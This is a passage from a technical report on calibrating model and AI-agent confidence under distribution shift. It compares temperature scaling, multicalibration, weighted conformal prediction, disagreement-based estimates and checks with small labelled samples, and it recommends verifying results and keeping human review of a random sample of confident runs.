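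The table gives the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy. For the last row, the researchers fitted the curve on images they had distorted to imitate shift.

| Correction | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | Artistic renditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.044 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.426 |
| Temperature scaling, adaptive | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.067 | 0.381 |
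| Spline | 0.045 | 0.196 | 0.131 | 0.454 |
| Spline, adaptive | 0.028 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.311 |
| Spline, distorted images | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.324 |

The distorted images helped most on the renditions but worsened calibration on ImageNet-V2 and ordinary photographs, much as texture images did in other experiments. The adaptive method barely changed calibration on ordinary photographs, because $\alpha$ is close to 1 there.

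However, the method detects a shift only if average confidence falls. When Li and colleagues moved MAI-UI-8B to professional software, the model's accuracy roughly halved but its confidence barely fell. That gives an $\alpha$ of 0.986, so the method would have kept the old correction almost unchanged.

Another approach changes how the model learns and needs no data from the new setting. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shapes. They also block any training step that would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images. On tissue slides, the method cut a variant of ECE by 40%. However, it requires retraining the model, and filtering out fine detail has no obvious equivalent for an agent's runs.

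### Calibration within many groups

Instead of correcting for one new mix of cases, a developer can build a predictor that is right on average within many groups. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, require a predictor $q$ to satisfy

$$\bigl|E_{\text{old}}[\,c(X)\,(Y-q(X))\,]\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

for every function $c$ in a chosen collection. A function can be 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, or it can weight cases more gradually. To build such a predictor, their algorithm repeatedly fits a simple model to the current predictor's errors, finds where the predictions are too high or too low, and adjusts them.

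The property survives reweighting because a covariate shift is itself a weighting. On the new data, the average gap between outcomes and predictions is

$$E_{\text{new}}[Y-q(X)]=E_{\text{old}}[\,w(X)\,(Y-q(X))\,]$$

If $w$ belongs to the collection, the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, even though the developer never saw the new data. In the running example, a predictor that gives familiar cases a confidence of 0.95 and unfamiliar ones 0.65 averages 0.80 on the old mix and 0.71 on the new one, matching its accuracy on both.

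This guarantee covers only the average within each group. A stronger version requires calibration at every score within every group, which takes more data.

Kim and colleagues tested the method by predicting 15-year mortality. They fitted predictors on one US health survey, in which 27.7% of people had died, and applied them to another with a different mix of people, in which 17.6% had died. Importance weighting was off by 2.4 percentage points in estimating the second rate, an ordinary random forest by 1.1 and a group-calibrated forest by 0.5. But among people aged 18 to 24, the group-calibrated forest was off by 1.8 points and importance weighting by almost nothing.

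The collection also has to match the real shift. In a second test, on voting, Kim and colleagues created increasingly strong artificial shifts. A forest that used decision trees to search for errors did well when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic model had generated it. Importance weighting stayed nearly unbiased under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites one later study in which group-calibrated predictors also matched or beat reweighting under covariate shift.

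For an agent, the groups could be types of task, tools or lengths of run. These groups would not protect it from concept shift, such as a page that displays "Saved" when nothing was saved. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* extends the theory to such changes, but its groups depend on outcomes as well as inputs and must include the actual shift, so a developer would have to anticipate how a signal like "Saved" might be wrong.

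### Conformal prediction with weights

Split conformal prediction, which sets the size of a region from past errors, can use the same weights. Tibshirani and colleagues give each old error the share

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

where $x$ is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinite error. The region's radius is the smallest error at which the shares add up to the intended coverage.

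In the earlier example, nine clicks missed their targets by 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 22, 40, 180 and 700 pixels, and 80% coverage without weights required a radius of 180 pixels. Suppose the five most accurate clicks came from consumer software and each have a weight of 0.5, while the other four and the new click come from professional software and each have a weight of 2. The weights total 12.5. Clicks with errors up to 180 pixels account for 8.5 of this, or 68%, and those with errors up to 700 pixels account for 10.5, or 84%, so 80% coverage now requires a radius of 700 pixels. For 90% coverage the radius is infinite, which shows that the old data is insufficient for that level.

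Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, with 5,000 random splits and an intended coverage of 90%.

| Setting | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Covariate shift, no weights | 82.2% |
| Covariate shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Covariate shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. Formal guarantees for a particular calibration set can be even weaker than the effective sample size suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one kind of input becomes 21 times as common and the rest hardly change. Any guarantee that scales with the largest weight is then only as strong as if the calibration set were 21 times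 smaller.

### Disagreement as a check without labels

Earlier researchers found that two separately trained networks disagree on about as many inputs as each gets wrong, which suggests a way to estimate accuracy without labels. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) explains why this works only if the ensemble of networks is calibrated.

When 80% of the networks answer "cat" and 20% answer "dog" for each photograph in a set, two randomly chosen networks disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If 80% of the photographs show cats, a random network is also wrong 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. If only half show cats after a shift, the error rate rises to 50%, but disagreement stays at 32%.

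The difference between disagreement and the error rate can't exceed a form of calibration error. But measuring calibration error on the new data requires labels, and a developer who has labels can measure the error rate directly. A developer also can't assume that calibration has stayed the same. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on a related set that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the shifted set. Large shifts tend to produce this kind of disagreement, so the estimate has the weakest support under large shifts, which is also where developers need it most.

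Disagreement can still be a warning of errors. In these tests, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, although the calibration theory doesn't explain why. Disagreement is a weaker warning when it comes from repeated runs of one agent, which share all their weights.

### Tests on agents

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 turned up none that used agents to test importance weighting, the Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble, calibration within groups or weighted conformal prediction. Such tests may exist, but they are not prominent. Researchers have tested agreement between runs as a way to rank the runs, but apparently not as a way to estimate an agent's success rate in a new environment.

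In the closest test of a label-free correction, the agent changed rather than its environment. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted confidence estimators on a search agent and applied them to the same agent after further reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions, AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.675 for Holistic Trajectory Calibration, and from 0.741 to 0.567 for the logistic-regression classifier that Subramani and colleagues had designed for tool calls.

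Agreement among answers stayed more reliable. Ren and colleagues kept each run's history fixed, sampled five short final answers and measured how much they agreed. More agreement meant a higher chance of a right answer both before and after the extra training. Their method, StaR-TTA, uses this agreement and the agreement between the old and new agents to reorder the estimator's scores, then turns the scores into probabilities with a curve fitted on the old agent.

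StaR-TTA had an average AUROC of 0.721 across four sets of questions, but better ranking did not always mean better calibration. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.800 and its ECE was 0.054. DACA, an existing label-free method that compares a model with its pretrained version, ranked answers worse there, with an AUROC of 0.668, but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.027. But its calibration was also unreliable, with an ECE of 0.310 on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. StaR-TTA's final curve comes from the old agent, so it could also be too high or too low throughout if the success rate changed.

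### What 20 or 40 labelled runs can show

Once some runs in the new environment have known outcomes, a developer can compare average confidence with the observed success rate. Suppose average confidence is 0.80 and 13 of the first 20 runs succeed, which is 65%. The Wilson interval gives the range of success rates compatible with $n$ runs and an observed rate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

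For a 95% interval, $z=1.96$.

| Runs | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.43 to 0.82 |
| 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.50 to 0.78 |

The interval for 20 runs includes 0.80, so the agent may be well calibrated on average. But it also includes 0.43, which would mean the agent is overconfident by 37 percentage points. With 40 runs at the same success rate, the interval excludes 0.80, so the developer can conclude that the agent is overconfident.

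A check that finds no problem is therefore weak reassurance. If the true success rate were 65%, the interval from 20 runs would exclude 0.80 only about 40% of the time, and the interval from 40 runs would exclude it about 70% of the time. The calculation assumes independent runs, so 40 attempts at the same few tasks or on one site provide less information than 40 varied ones. A developer who recalculates the interval after every run and stops as soon as it excludes 0.80 will raise false alarms more than 5% of the time.

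Matching averages can also hide errors that cancel out, such as underconfidence early in a run and overconfidence later. Checking each stage separately would take more runs.

### Refitting with few runs

With 40 runs, a developer can estimate one number reasonably well but not many. Suppose the developer lowers all confidence scores by a single amount so that their average matches the observed success rate. If the true rate is 65%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 8 points. If the developer instead splits the runs into five confidence levels of eight runs each and corrects each level separately, the standard error for each is about 17 points, and the corrections would mostly reflect chance.

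Extra parameters can worsen calibration even with thousands of examples. In the Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble experiments, temperature scaling and vector scaling, which fits separate numbers for each class, were both fitted on 25,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE on all six shifted test sets, including the sketches, where its ECE was 0.158 compared with 0.204 for vector scaling.

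When a single probability of success is the only score, a temperature can move it towards 50% but never past it, so no temperature could have lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73% to its success rate of 35%. Adding a constant to the log-odds can move the score past 50%. Lowering a confidence of 0.80 to 0.65 takes a constant of about −0.77, which would also lower 0.90 to 0.81 and 0.60 to 0.41. The developer then needs fresh runs to check the result, because average confidence will match the success rate on the runs used for fitting even if the correction is poor. Base-rate correction, which adjusts the odds to an estimate of the new success rate, lowered ECE on two text-classification datasets in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026). However, Cao found that even using the true success rates left large errors for some coding agents.

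### Acting before labels exist

Until outcomes are known, the simplest precaution is to raise the confidence threshold. This helps only if more confident actions are still more often right. Li and colleagues' digit-weighted score met this condition for another model, EvoCUA-8B, on professional software. Refusing the least confident half of its clicks avoided 79% of the wrong ones, but 19% of the remaining clicks were wrong.

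A stricter threshold can also leave the agent with nothing it can do on its own. For example, if its confidence may be 15 points too high in the new environment, even a stated confidence of 1.0 could mean 0.85. That is below the earlier threshold of 0.9, so the agent should always ask a person.

An agent can justify proceeding by checking the results of its actions instead of relying on its stated confidence. For example, it can run a program's tests, look up a booking it has just made or reload a page to see whether a change was saved. Suppose half the runs in a new environment succeed, and a check passes 95% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones. A pass raises the chance of success from 50% to 83%. Passing a second, independent check with the same error rates would raise it to 96%, but rereading the same misleading message would add nothing. The 20% figure may be wrong in the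 new environment, so checks should examine the final state as directly as possible. For actions that the agent can't undo, such as payments, it has to check before acting.

The remaining option is to ask a person. Hathidara found that acting selectively on confidence worked better after calibration training, but tested this only in the simulated household where the agent had trained. In a new environment, a developer could have a person review all of the first 40 or so tasks, which would prevent some failures and supply the labels for checking and refitting. If people later review only low-confidence runs, the labels will provide little information about the runs that go ahead unchecked, where overconfidence does harm. Reviewers should therefore keep checking a random sample of confident runs, especially on websites that keep changing.
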